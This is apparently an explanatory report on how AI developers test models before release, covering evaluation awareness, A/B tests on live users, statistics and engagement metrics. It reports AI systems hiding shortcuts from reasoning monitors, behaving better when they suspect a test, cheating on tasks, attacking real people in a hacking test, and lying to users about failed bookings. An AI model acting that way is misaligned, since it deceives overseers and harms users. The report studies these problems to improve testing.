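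*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the training signal put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A release test that searched the reasoning for admissions of shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement even though the model was getting worse.

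Training applies much stronger pressure than a few rounds of revision, so a developer that retests five times should expect a milder version of this. OpenAI had a related problem with its own release tests. It used to rerun its tests of dangerous abilities on models after adding safeguards, but in 2025 it called that approach flawed and began assessing each safeguard separately. A model that has learned to refuse will score badly on a test of weapons knowledge, but anyone who gets past the refusal may still be able to extract that knowledge.

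A repaired model may have learned only to pass the test it failed. This is less of a worry if the developer retests it with scenarios that someone outside the training team wrote after the repair, because those scenarios cannot have influenced the repair. If the model fails 1% of the old scenarios and 9% of the new ones, it has mostly learned to pass the old test.

Finding the cause of a failure helps even more. Engineers might discover that the reward signal rewarded finished tasks whether or not the model had permission. If they correct the signal, retrain without using the gate's scenarios, and the model stops overstepping, the pass is good evidence because they didn't train the model to pass the test. The developer can also test the diagnosis, for example by checking whether the model takes fewer unapproved actions in tasks unlike any in the test. If the engineers know only that the eleventh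 version passed and the tenth did not, they have much less reason to trust the result.

A second test can also help if it fails for different reasons. Two independent tests that each catch 90% of bad candidates together miss 1%, which cuts the chance that at least one of ten bad candidates gets through from 65% to about 10%. But tests often miss the same candidates. If 5% of bad candidates behave well whenever they recognize a test, adding more tests they can recognize won't catch them, and the chance that at least one of ten bad candidates gets through can't fall below 40%.

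### Models that suspect a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute on its tests of unreleased models, finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

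A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring whether suspicion affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

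The essay mainly criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how much, or in which direction, the model's suspicion of being tested changed its behaviour. A model that suspects a test may behave better, as one would expect, or worse, because it thinks nothing is at stake. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it believes the situation is simulated.

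Newer models behaved better in tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. A release gate based on these tests would give the same result whichever explanation is correct.

An informal experiment suggests that telling a model it is in a benchmark can greatly reduce how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only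 fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single environment, and its author calls it tentative. If a release test allowed cheating in up to 10% of runs, Fable 5.2 would have passed with the line and failed without it.

If half of the bad candidates that a test would have caught now detect the test and behave well, the catch rate in the earlier example drops from 90% to 45%, and a bad candidate is more likely to pass than to fail. A pass is much weaker evidence of safety than it was a year or two ago. A failure is still informative, because a model that misbehaves even when it suspects it is being tested has a real fault.

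For tests of ability, OpenAI's 2025 framework has a partial answer to deliberate underperformance, which it calls sandbagging. It calls for either finding a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. There is no equivalent upper limit for behaviour. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, in addition to running fixed tests, OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use and has other AI agents look for misbehaviour. Internal use gives the model real work, which is less recognizable as a test. Replayed user conversations have a similar advantage, since GPT-5.2 took them for tests about as rarely as it did real traffic. However, monitoring can also change how models behave. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their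 reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

A developer could also run every release test twice, once with a hint that the situation is a test and once without, and judge the candidate by the worse result. For Fable 5.2 in this experiment, that result would be 34% instead of 7%. Even 34% may be too low if the model treated some of the runs without the hint as tests.

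## A/B tests of candidate models on live users

Like internal use, an A/B test gives a candidate real work, which the model is less likely to classify as a test. A/B tests also measure things that stored prompts cannot, such as whether people come back the next day. The drawback is that some users get a model whose faults the developer does not yet know.

### How the experiment works

The developer picks users at random and divides them into groups. A control group keeps the current model, and each other group gets one candidate. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu) describes the usual assignment as persistent, meaning that a user gets the same variant on every visit. Otherwise, the developer couldn't tell which model had led a user to return.

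Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the model. The groups also have to be tested at the same time. *Sports Agent* (2026) compares a chatbot for sports data in July 2026 with an improved version in October. The share of users who returned exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high in October. The new version may well be better, but the sports calendar had also changed, and the October users may have differed from the July users. A control group still using the July version in October would have separated the effect of the new version from these other differences.

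Before the test starts, the developer should set the main metric, the test's length, the number of users and the decision rule. A common rule is to release a candidate if the 95% interval for its improvement lies entirely above zero. If the candidate is mainly meant to be cheaper to run, the developer might only require that the interval exclude a loss of more than, say, half a percentage point.

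Meta has published unusually detailed results from this kind of test. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gave the new model to 10% of traffic, used another 10% as the control group, and compared the two groups over seven days. Its two main engagement metrics were "breadth" and "depth". Breadth is the share of periods in which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all.

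Seven of the eight models that Meta deployed after the public launch improved on their predecessors. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12. In offline tests, an automated grader trained on people's preferences had scored its answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testing. With live users, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had overfitted the model to the grader, and they now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the rates on the two sets of prompts, as a warning. The A/B test was a fair check because the users, unlike the grader, had not scored the model during training.

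The depth metric has its own weakness, because a model can change which users are included in the average. Suppose half of a group's users send 2 messages a week and half send 20, for an average of 11. If a candidate drives away half of the light users, the average for the rest rises to 14, although nobody has sent an extra message. Breadth would fall, so Meta is right to report both.

### How many users a test needs

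For a metric that is either yes or no for each user, such as returning the next day, the usual rule for the size of each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference the developer wants to detect. The rule uses the same standards as Miller's example: an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, called 80% *power*, and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, show where the 16 comes from. The standard error of the gap between two equal groups is √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n). An observed gap counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of tests to clear that bar, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² = 15.7, which they round up.

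| Change to detect | Users needed per group |
|---|---|
| Next-day return rises from 40% to 40.5% | 154,000 |
| Next-day return rises from 40% to 40.1% | 3,840,000 |
| A rare harm rises from 0.07% to 0.14% of users | 34,000 |
| A rare harm rises from 0.07% to 0.077% of users | 2,400,000 |

The 40% and the increases are invented for illustration. The 0.07% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about this share of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It does not measure how many users a model has harmed.

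Developers look for very small improvements. *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (2025) reports tests of a model that suggests searches on the video app Kuaishou. Each group contained 20% of users, and over 15 days next-day return rose by 0.07% to 0.65%, depending on the version. An experiment on a few thousand people has almost no chance of detecting such small changes.

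Tests that are too small can also produce large but unreliable results. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test of two web pages that reported a 337% improvement after 3 of 82 visitors to one page and 12 of 75 visitors to the other took the desired action. They calculate that the test needed about 41,600 visitors per page to detect even a 10% improvement, which would already be large for a single change, and conclude that nobody should trust the result.

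Another Meta test shows how much a comparison of models depends on the metric. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three variants of a chat model with different amounts of reward for answers likely to get a heart emoji, then randomly assigned users to them. About 0.1% of messages in the control group got a heart. The rate was 9.7% higher for the moderate variant and 28% higher for the aggressive one, which also said goodbye to users far more often.

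With a million prompts per group, those increases amount to about 97 and 280 extra hearts on top of 1,000. The 95% interval for the moderate variant's gain ran from 0.7% to 18.7%. Han and colleagues calculated this interval as if every prompt were independent, but they had randomized users rather than prompts, and a user who likes sending hearts may send several. Miller found the same problem with exam questions about the same passage. If the true standard error were only 9% larger, the moderate variant's gain would no longer be significant. The aggressive variant's result looks solid, because its gain would remain significant unless the standard error were about three times as large.

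Even when tests are large and correctly analysed, the share of winners that are false is higher than the 5% error rate suggests. Kohavi and colleagues collected estimates of how often new ideas succeed in A/B tests, from 8% for Airbnb's search to 33% at Microsoft. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes and 100 are real improvements. With 80% power, it detects 80 of them. Of the other 900, 2.5% will show a significant improvement by luck, adding about 22 false winners. More than a fifth of the apparent successes are therefore false, and at 20% power more than half would be. Meta's seven successes in eight suggest that its chat models had better odds, perhaps because each one had already beaten its predecessor offline.

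### Rare harms

The table shows that detecting a doubling of the rare harm takes fewer users than detecting the half-point rise in next-day return. In a test with 154,000 users per group, about 108 users in the control group and 216 in the candidate's group would be expected to be affected. The developer could hardly miss this gap of six standard errors if it counted the affected users, but without that count, even a much larger test would not reveal the harm.

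OpenAI's small A/B tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. OpenAI later said that its tests before the April 2025 GPT-4o update lacked the right signals to measure the model's sycophancy in enough detail. Testing on more users would not have supplied those signals. Overall satisfaction is a poor substitute for counting problem cases directly, because an extra 0.07% of users giving bad ratings would hardly change the average, and people whose delusions a model encourages may rate it highly.

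Counting affected users is harder than the formula implies because OpenAI's search for conversations about mental health emergencies raises false alarms, as graders that look for rare faults do. Suppose a detector finds 80% of affected users and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. If the true rate doubled, the share of users flagged would rise only from about 0.56% to 0.61%, and the developer would need about 300,000 users per group to detect the change, instead of 34,000. Having clinicians review the flagged conversations would remove many of the false alarms, but it would be slow, and more people would read users' most private messages.

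Because these events are so rare, OpenAI also tests models offline on conversations chosen for their difficulty. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future releases. Offline tests can show that a candidate handles such conversations worse, and they don't expose users to it. A live count is still useful because the test conversations may not resemble real ones.

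A small A/B test can be falsely reassuring about harm. With 5,000 users per group, a candidate that doubled the rate from 0.07% to 0.14% would affect about seven people on average, compared with three or four in the control group, and the test would usually find no significant difference. The developer should therefore look at the upper end of the interval and ask whether it could accept an increase that large. As the last row of the table shows, a 10% increase in a harm this rare is far too small for most tests to detect, but in a product with 500 million weekly users it would affect 35,000 more people a week.

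### What a short test misses

Some users use a model more at first because it is new, and others dislike it at first because it has changed. Both reactions fade, so results from the first week may not predict later ones. Some companies run longer tests to check for this. *WeSearch* (2026) tested a new search model for WeChat in one-week trials and then in a month-long one. In the longer trial, users still clicked on results 0.68% more often and spent 0.71% longer on the results page.

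A long test still needs a control group. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) compared three versions of a nutrition chatbot over seven weeks. Use of all three declined, but users of the full version spent significantly more days with the chatbot than users of the baseline did. A test of the full version alone would have shown only the decline.

Different metrics can also move in opposite directions over time. *MemUse* (2026), a four-month study of chatbots that remember earlier conversations, found that sessions per user fell from 13.4 in November to 10.3 in February, while words per session rose from 152 to 245. A developer could therefore conclude that interest was falling or growing, depending on which metric it used. Participants had a monthly target of about 2,000 words, so the figures don't show how people would use the chatbots without one.

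More users cannot make up for a short test. If a model makes some people dependent on it only after two months of daily use, a one-week test will find no cases, even with ten million users. Harm may also be concentrated in the heaviest users, whose results have little weight in an average across all users. A developer can analyse these users separately, but if they are 2% of the sample, a test with 154,000 users per group includes only about 3,000 heavy users in each group.

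A chatbot's memory can carry effects into and out of a test, a problem that most websites do not have. ChatGPT can use information from earlier chats in new ones, and OpenAI said that this had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a general effect. A candidate starts the test with memories that users built up with the old model. If it tends to store flattering notes about a user and then build on them, the effect may take weeks to appear. The notes can also outlast the test and may keep shaping answers after users return to the old model. A developer could measure some of this by separately analysing new users, who have no memories yet.

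Fast release schedules make long tests difficult. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. A one-week test could span more than 30 checkpoints. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports an A/B test of Composer 1.5 in which users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Response times also fell by 10.3%, so part of the improvement may be due to speed rather than better code. Cursor runs its offline evaluations on each checkpoint before release. On this schedule, it can use a live test lasting weeks to judge its training process but not a particular checkpoint.

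One remedy is to keep a small random group on the old model for several months after everyone else has moved. For a product with 100 million users, 1% would be a million people, enough to detect slow changes in common behaviour and a doubling of many rare harms. The company has to keep running a model it would like to switch off and withhold from that group an update it believes is better. This still seems worthwhile for a major change in a model's personality.

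### Stopping early and testing many metrics

The 5% false-alarm rate assumes that the developer analyses the data once, at the planned end. Results fluctuate as data accumulate, so a developer who checks repeatedly can stop when chance makes a difference look significant. If there is no real difference and the developer checks five times at even intervals, stopping as soon as the result is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%.

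A developer that checks the results five times can keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% by requiring a *p-value* below about 1.6% at each check. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.) The rule for stopping because of harm should be looser than the rule for declaring success, because a false alarm about harm delays an update, while waiting for strong evidence leaves people using a harmful model.

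Testing many metrics has a similar effect. If a candidate is no different from the current model on 20 independent metrics, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement. Real metrics are correlated, so the chance is usually lower, but a team that wants to release its model can still choose the metric that came out well.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of metrics. *SERM* (2026), on a language model that judges the relevance of search results, reports four metrics from an A/B test, so the corrected threshold would be 1.25%. Negative user feedback and two metrics of how often people changed their search pass, with p-values of 0.23% or less. Return within 14 days, which the paper presented as a sign of long-term engagement, rose by 0.0359% but does not pass, with a p-value of 2.78%. The ordinary 5% threshold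 would have been fair if the team had named return within 14 days as the single main metric in advance.

A developer that tracks 50 possible harms and strictly corrects for multiple comparisons, by requiring a p-value below 0.1% for each, will miss real harms. It would do better to read conversations or repeat the test on new users when a result is moderately suspicious.

### Users who do not know which model they have

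In most A/B tests, users do not know which variant they have, and many do not know that a test is running. In *Please do not A/B test my workflow*, Claude Code user ramoz (2026) objected to an unannounced experiment with how the tool planned its work. One commenter replied that such tests are not wrong in themselves, but that making a tool much less effective for some users is unacceptable. Another thought language models were a special case because their results are already hard to reproduce. A company measuring whether a coding tool helps its staff also has a practical reason to object, because a hidden test could change the tool halfway through the study.

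Partly disclosing a test can also cause trouble. In April 2026 Anthropic tested a pricing change for Claude Code on about 2% of new sign-ups, but also changed web pages that everyone could see. It reversed the web page changes after complaints. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, then wondered whether the test was still running out of public view. The test concerned price, not a model, but it shows how quickly an experiment on a few customers can damage other customers' trust in a company.

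The best defence of A/B tests is that the alternative is often worse. A developer that releases an update to everyone at once exposes even more people to an unproven model, and has no control group to help it detect the damage. But this doesn't justify keeping the tests secret, because a developer can tell users that it runs experiments, and let them opt out, without revealing which variant each person has. Some people will opt out, making the sample slightly less representative, but that seems a small loss when people use the model at work or for personal advice.

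Asking for volunteers goes further, as OpenAI planned to do in some cases with its "alpha" phase. The developer can still assign volunteers to models at random, so the comparison between groups remains fair. But the results may not apply to other users, since people who sign up to try unfinished software are probably more confident with it and quicker to notice when something is wrong.

Consent matters most when the developer already suspects a harm, because the evidence then comes from users being harmed. In the example with 34,000 users per group, a candidate that doubled the rate from 0.07% to 0.14% would affect about 24 extra people during the test. A general notice in the terms of service is not adequate consent to that risk. The developer should first check its suspicion using replayed conversations and clinicians' reviews, and test the candidate on live users only once it has good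 reason to expect no increase in harm.

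## Engagement and satisfaction as grounds for release

An A/B test can record almost anything that users do, so the developer has to decide which changes count in a candidate's favour. *Engagement metrics* measure how much people use a product, and *satisfaction metrics* measure whether they say they like an answer. Both can be collected quickly and cheaply from real users, but neither directly measures whether the model benefited them.

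### What the measures count

| Measure | What the developer counts | What can raise it without helping users |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up and down | Ratings that users choose to give an answer | Flattery, or a confident error that the user misses |
| Side-by-side preference | How often users pick one of two answers to the same prompt | The same, plus length and polish |
| Conversation length | Messages per session | Answers that need correcting, or a question at the end of every reply |
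| Next-day or weekly return | Share of users who come back | Unfinished problems, habit or dependence |
| Subscriptions | Share of users who start or keep paying | Attachment to the model, or forgotten renewals |

Some measures of engagement, such as conversation length, can fall when a model gets better. A model that fixes a spreadsheet formula on the first attempt will have a shorter conversation than one that needs five attempts.

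People pay for things they feel unable to do without, so even subscriptions can be inflated, though the payment may make them seem the hardest measure to inflate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Replika, an app for creating AI friends, began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies.

Return rates have the same ambiguity. Suppose a developer tests a candidate on 100,000 people, and 41% return the next day, compared with 40% for the current model. The extra 1,000 people may have come back because the candidate writes better code, so yesterday's program worked and they had another one to write. Or the candidate may agree more readily in personal conversations. It told them they were right in a quarrel with their partner, and they came back to hear it again instead of talking to the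 partner. Testing more users would measure the return rate more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

The developer can learn more by checking what returning users do. A rise in return visits that comes mostly from programming is more reassuring than one that comes from late-night conversations about relationships. This check is still inconclusive, since some of those conversations may contain good advice.

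### Conversation length, return and hearts

Companion-app makers have been fairly open about wanting to retain users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) call user retention the overall metric that companies often aim to optimise. They worked on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, and typically measured retention as the share of users active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Their chatbot was tiny by today's standards, but the experiment still illustrates well how engagement metrics can give conflicting results.

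The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and a second model chose which one to send. One version of the second model chose the reply most likely to keep the conversation going, another chose the reply the user was least likely to ask the chatbot to redo, and a third combined the two aims. Each version was used with a separate group of new users for 30 days. The changes below are relative to a group whose chatbot had no second model.

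| Aim of the second model | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the conversation going | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Avoid requests for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so choosing by length would have been a mistake even on commercial grounds. The margins on the retention figures are about 4.5 points. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) also found that among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, the 10% with the longest sessions came back for fewer sessions. That is only a correlation, and people who like long sessions may differ in other ways.

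Chai's star ratings suggest that avoiding bad replies matters more than earning top ratings. About 84% of ratings were the maximum of four stars, so a top rating does little to distinguish good replies from ordinary ones. Training the second model to predict ratings of at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, while training it to predict four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error.

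Meta chose the heart emoji as its signal of satisfaction partly because hearts were correlated with retention. Han and colleagues found that users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for some differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent on the first day, but people who already like a product may both give more hearts and stay longer.

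Han and colleagues also trained a model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. They proposed using this score to block releases that would make users less happy, alongside checks on helpfulness, facts and safety. Meta could therefore forecast hearts very well, but the correlation doesn't show whether hearts are a good measure of quality, and other results in the same work are discouraging. The variant trained most heavily for hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The predictor also gave lower scores to some correct refusals, so using it as the only release check could block a candidate for being safer.

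The variants trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, because users tend to leave a heart when a conversation is ending. Selecting for conversation length would probably increase follow-up questions, so two reasonable measures of whether people like a chatbot could change its behavior in opposite ways.

### Do users reward flattery?

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. Half got a version instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other half got one instructed to treat them as unjustified.

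On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the flattering version rated its answers 0.46 points (9%) higher and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 0.61 points (13%) higher. They were also 1.03 points more certain that they had been in the right, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The percentage gains in rated quality and likelihood of reuse were the same in an experiment where 804 people imagined themselves in disputes that others had posted online.

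The work appeared in *Science* the next year with a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 participants. This version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also reports on messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

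These experiments had no neutral version. The researchers tried neutral answers but found that people often took them as approval. The comparison model disapproved of what the user had done, so part of the gap may come from people disliking criticism. Two real candidates would usually differ much less. Participants also rated their intention to return right after a single conversation, and a 13% higher score does not mean that 13% more people will return.

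The 2025 results suggest that a developer could not correct for this well by asking users whether a model is honest with them, because participants described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

Ratings from ordinary use also provide evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who want to be told what to do may give more generous ratings.

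Anthropic trains *preference models* to predict which answer people would prefer, and uses them as a reward signal. Sharma and colleagues also tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. The answers it chose were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as answers picked at random. Careful preference data may therefore be less biased than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but in this test they did not solve the problem.

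The average rating can also hide what happens to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users asked for help with a harmful habit, and only 2% would reward the model for encouraging it. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged the habit in them, while giving everyone else proper advice. In another setting, it learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, because they could not see the error and rated the lie highly.

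The study used simulated users designed to be exploitable, so it does not show how often this happens in real products. But it describes a candidate that could do well in an A/B test. If 2% of users switch from thumbs-down to thumbs-up, the approval rate rises by two percentage points, and the other 98% have no reason to complain. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often failed to detect the change in behavior.

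### The OpenAI and MIT study

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT with researchers from the MIT Media Lab. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) collected 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 from the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode and the rest from randomly chosen voice users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of each group did. The researchers also used automated tools to analyze more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content.

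The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so the answers may not represent users in general. The researchers therefore also ran a 28-day trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full.

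People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and socialised less with other people. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and reported more compulsive use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's earlier scores.

The study doesn't establish that heavy use harms people, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not how long participants used the chatbot. Participants who socialised less at the start went on to use it slightly more. Adjusting for earlier scores corrects for some of this, but not for events during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was also modest, at −0.22. Even if the relationship were entirely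 causal, time spent would account for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain why participants on average became a little less lonely and socialised a little less. Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished, and the results are too favourable if people who were doing badly were more likely to drop out.

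In one randomized experiment, people assigned an engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned text, so a change of manner and medium increased use by about 40%. After adjusting for time spent, people assigned either of the voices tested were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text. This adjustment is a mistake for a release decision, because it excludes any harm that a voice does by getting people to talk for longer. The developer needs to know how everyone assigned the voice fared, including any effect of the extra minutes.

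The researchers also paid participants $100 and told them to log in every day, so the trial could not show whether people return because a model helps them. The trial did not include extreme use either. The heaviest participant averaged 28 minutes a day, whereas some of the people whose crises Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe used ChatGPT for many hours a day. Heavy use seems a good reason to examine a candidate more closely, but this study does not establish that heavy use is itself harmful.

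### "Healthy engagement" at OpenAI

Before OpenAI tracked engagement, its researchers mostly cared whether a demonstration was impressive, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, came from consumer software companies and wanted to know how people used the product. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that this was controversial and that some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used the product.

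By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and the GPT-4o update that the company released and then withdrew that month had done well on it. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokesperson said the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

That defence covers only one of the two explanations in the earlier example. The phrase "healthy engagement" implies that some engagement is unhealthy, but it is not a metric until OpenAI says how it tells the two apart, because a plain return rate counts both.

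In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. The goals in a linked memo included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

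The target put pressure on the people choosing models at a time when OpenAI believed that its safer model was less popular. If two candidates are equally capable, a team with a 5% target has a reason to prefer the warmer, more agreeable one. The memo does not prove that OpenAI later chose models by their return rates, because a company can also meet such a target through advertising, new features and other means.

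Other developers also kept using engagement as a main measure. Nie and colleagues report that in 2026 Meta was still judging new models for its AI characters by how many people used them and how much.

### What users know that developers don't

The case for these metrics is stronger than this evidence may suggest. A model that people stop using no longer helps them, even if experts rate it highly. Users also know what they were trying to do and whether the answer worked, while a developer's graders often know neither. Han and colleagues make this argument against relying on paid annotators, who follow written guidelines and may have different priorities from the product's users.

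Return rates also contain some information that instant ratings lack. A user may give code a thumbs-up in the morning, find in the evening that it doesn't run, and stay away the next day. And for many requests, such as a recipe or a formula, a chatbot can hardly win users over with flattery, because they can find out whether the answer works.

Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot every evening may reasonably resent a company that decides for them that this is dependence. Developers that overrule their users' preferences need a better reason than a feeling that users should want something else.

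This defence is strongest when users can see the consequences of an answer and weakest when the answer changes how they judge it. Sharma and colleagues found both cases in users' ratings of Claude. People who sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it gave a thumbs-up less often than average, while people who adopted a false belief with Claude's help gave one more often than average, and most of them still held the belief.

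A rise in satisfaction is therefore weak grounds for releasing a model that gives personal advice, and better grounds for releasing one that writes code. In either case, developers should investigate a sharp fall but not automatically reject the model. GPT-5's cooler reception came partly from behaviour that OpenAI had changed on purpose, and a rule against releasing any model that lowers satisfaction would make sycophancy very hard to remove once users had got used to it.

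### Slower and more direct measures

After withdrawing the April 2025 update, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not explain there how it would measure this. The simplest way is to ask people again after a few weeks whether an answer helped them.

A delay would catch the regretted messages, because by then the user knows how the other person reacted. It would do little about the false beliefs, since a user who is still convinced will give the same high rating a month later. The people who reply may also be unrepresentative. Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied after a month, and that 20% of the satisfied users answer the survey but only 5% of the others do, because many of them have left. The developer gets 1,400 good ratings and 150 bad ones, and concludes that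 90% of users are satisfied when the true figure is 70%. A comparison between two candidates is still fair if satisfied and dissatisfied users each reply at the same rate in both groups, but a candidate that drives away its unhappy users would look better than it is.

A developer can measure users' wellbeing without asking them to judge the model. It could randomly assign volunteers to the old or new model and compare their scores for loneliness or dependence after a month. For an average score, the rule for group size becomes n ≈ 16 × s² ÷ d², where s is the standard deviation between people and d is the difference to detect. In the MIT trial, loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77 on a scale from 1 to 4. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 950 people per group, or fewer if the analysis adjusts for their starting scores. If people dropped out at the same rate as in that trial,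 the developer would have to recruit about 4,900 people in total.

A large company could afford this trial. Paying $100 to each person who finishes would cost about $190,000. Time is a bigger obstacle, but OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, or about one every ten weeks. A month-long trial of each would have been possible. Like a long A/B test, the trial could still miss harm that develops slowly or affects only a few heavy users, whom Phang and colleagues recommend studying separately.

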